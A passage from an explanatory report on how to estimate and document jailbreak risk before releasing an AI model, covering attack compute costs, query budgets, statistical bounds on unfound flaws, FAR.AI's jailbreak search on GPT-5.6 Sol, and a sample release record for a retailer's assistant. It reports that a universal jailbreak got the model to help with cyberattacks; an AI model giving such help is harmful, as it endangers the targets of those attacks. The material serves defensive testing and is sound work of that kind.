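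The choice of attack mattered more. On the same large version, a gradient-based attack needed about 400 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests, while ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion. A company that tested only the gradient-based attack would overestimate the computation an attacker needs by a factor of about 17. All the models in the study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so its figures can't be used to estimate how much computation an attack on a leading commercial model would need.

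The retailer could more easily count queries. *Fair ASR* (2026) observes that many studies let each attack keep its original search settings, which makes their success rates hard to compare. It proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less credit to successes that took more queries. This count would also help the retailer decide how many blocked messages to allow before suspending an account.

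### GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI's July 2026 search for universal jailbreaks found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it a useful test of these methods. Good–Turing and capture–recapture can't be used without findings, but the rule of three can. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks succeeds, the share that would succeed is probably below 0.3%. But FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million attacks, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. This limit also assumes that the tests missed no successes.

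*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that its result is not a certificate of safety, and that FAR.AI tested a representative set of attacks and deliberately held some back. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Their essay covers this in one sentence and gives no success rate or cost, so readers can't tell how much time or money the search took.

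The two reports are compatible, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, contributed to both. FAR.AI used fixed combinations of known techniques, so another method could succeed where those failed. The reports may also define universal jailbreaks differently. The essay describes them as working consistently across a wide variety of harmful requests and doesn't mention FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. A company could have accurately announced that result, but if the essay is right, a claim that the model had no universal jailbreak would have been false.

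### What a release decision can state

The retailer's managers can write their decision in the same way, with enough detail for someone else to see what the testing covered. For the new assistant, the record might contain these entries:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Methods | Four testers, an outside firm, an attacker model that revises its attempts, and trial use by staff, all on version 3.2 with the filter on |
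| Effort | 400 hours by the testers, 80 by the firm, 5,000 staff conversations and 50,000 automated queries |
| Findings | 41 flaws. Developers repaired and retested 36, and the head of support accepted five minor ones until March. No address leaked in 3,000 attempts |
| Untested areas | Polish emails, conversations longer than 20 messages, and transcripts of phone calls |
| Conditions for retesting | A new model, tool or source of text, a confirmed leak, or six months without a full test |

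Each estimate in the record should appear with its assumption. For example, "below 0.1%" should read "below 0.1% for attacks like the 3,000 we tried". The estimate of 21 unfound flaws is too uncertain to use as a count, but it gives the managers a reason to keep developers available for repairs after the release. The managers shouldn't combine the estimates into one probability that the assistant is safe, because the estimates measure different things and none covers Polish emails.

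The list of untested areas should also include areas the testers barely tried. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing to estimate how much of a system's use falls in conditions with too little test data, as well as in those with none. For the retailer, Portuguese, which the testers tried only twice, belongs on the list almost as much as Polish, which they never tried.

Whether the managers should release the assistant depends on what an unknown flaw could do. If the refund tool limits each customer to $40 a month, they can accept a lot of uncertainty about refund attacks. They need stronger evidence before giving the assistant access to every customer's address.

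Someone needs to be responsible for noticing when the conditions for retesting are met, just as each flaw needs an owner. If the supplier changes the model a week after the release, somebody has to run the 3,000 attempts again, which would cost about $30.
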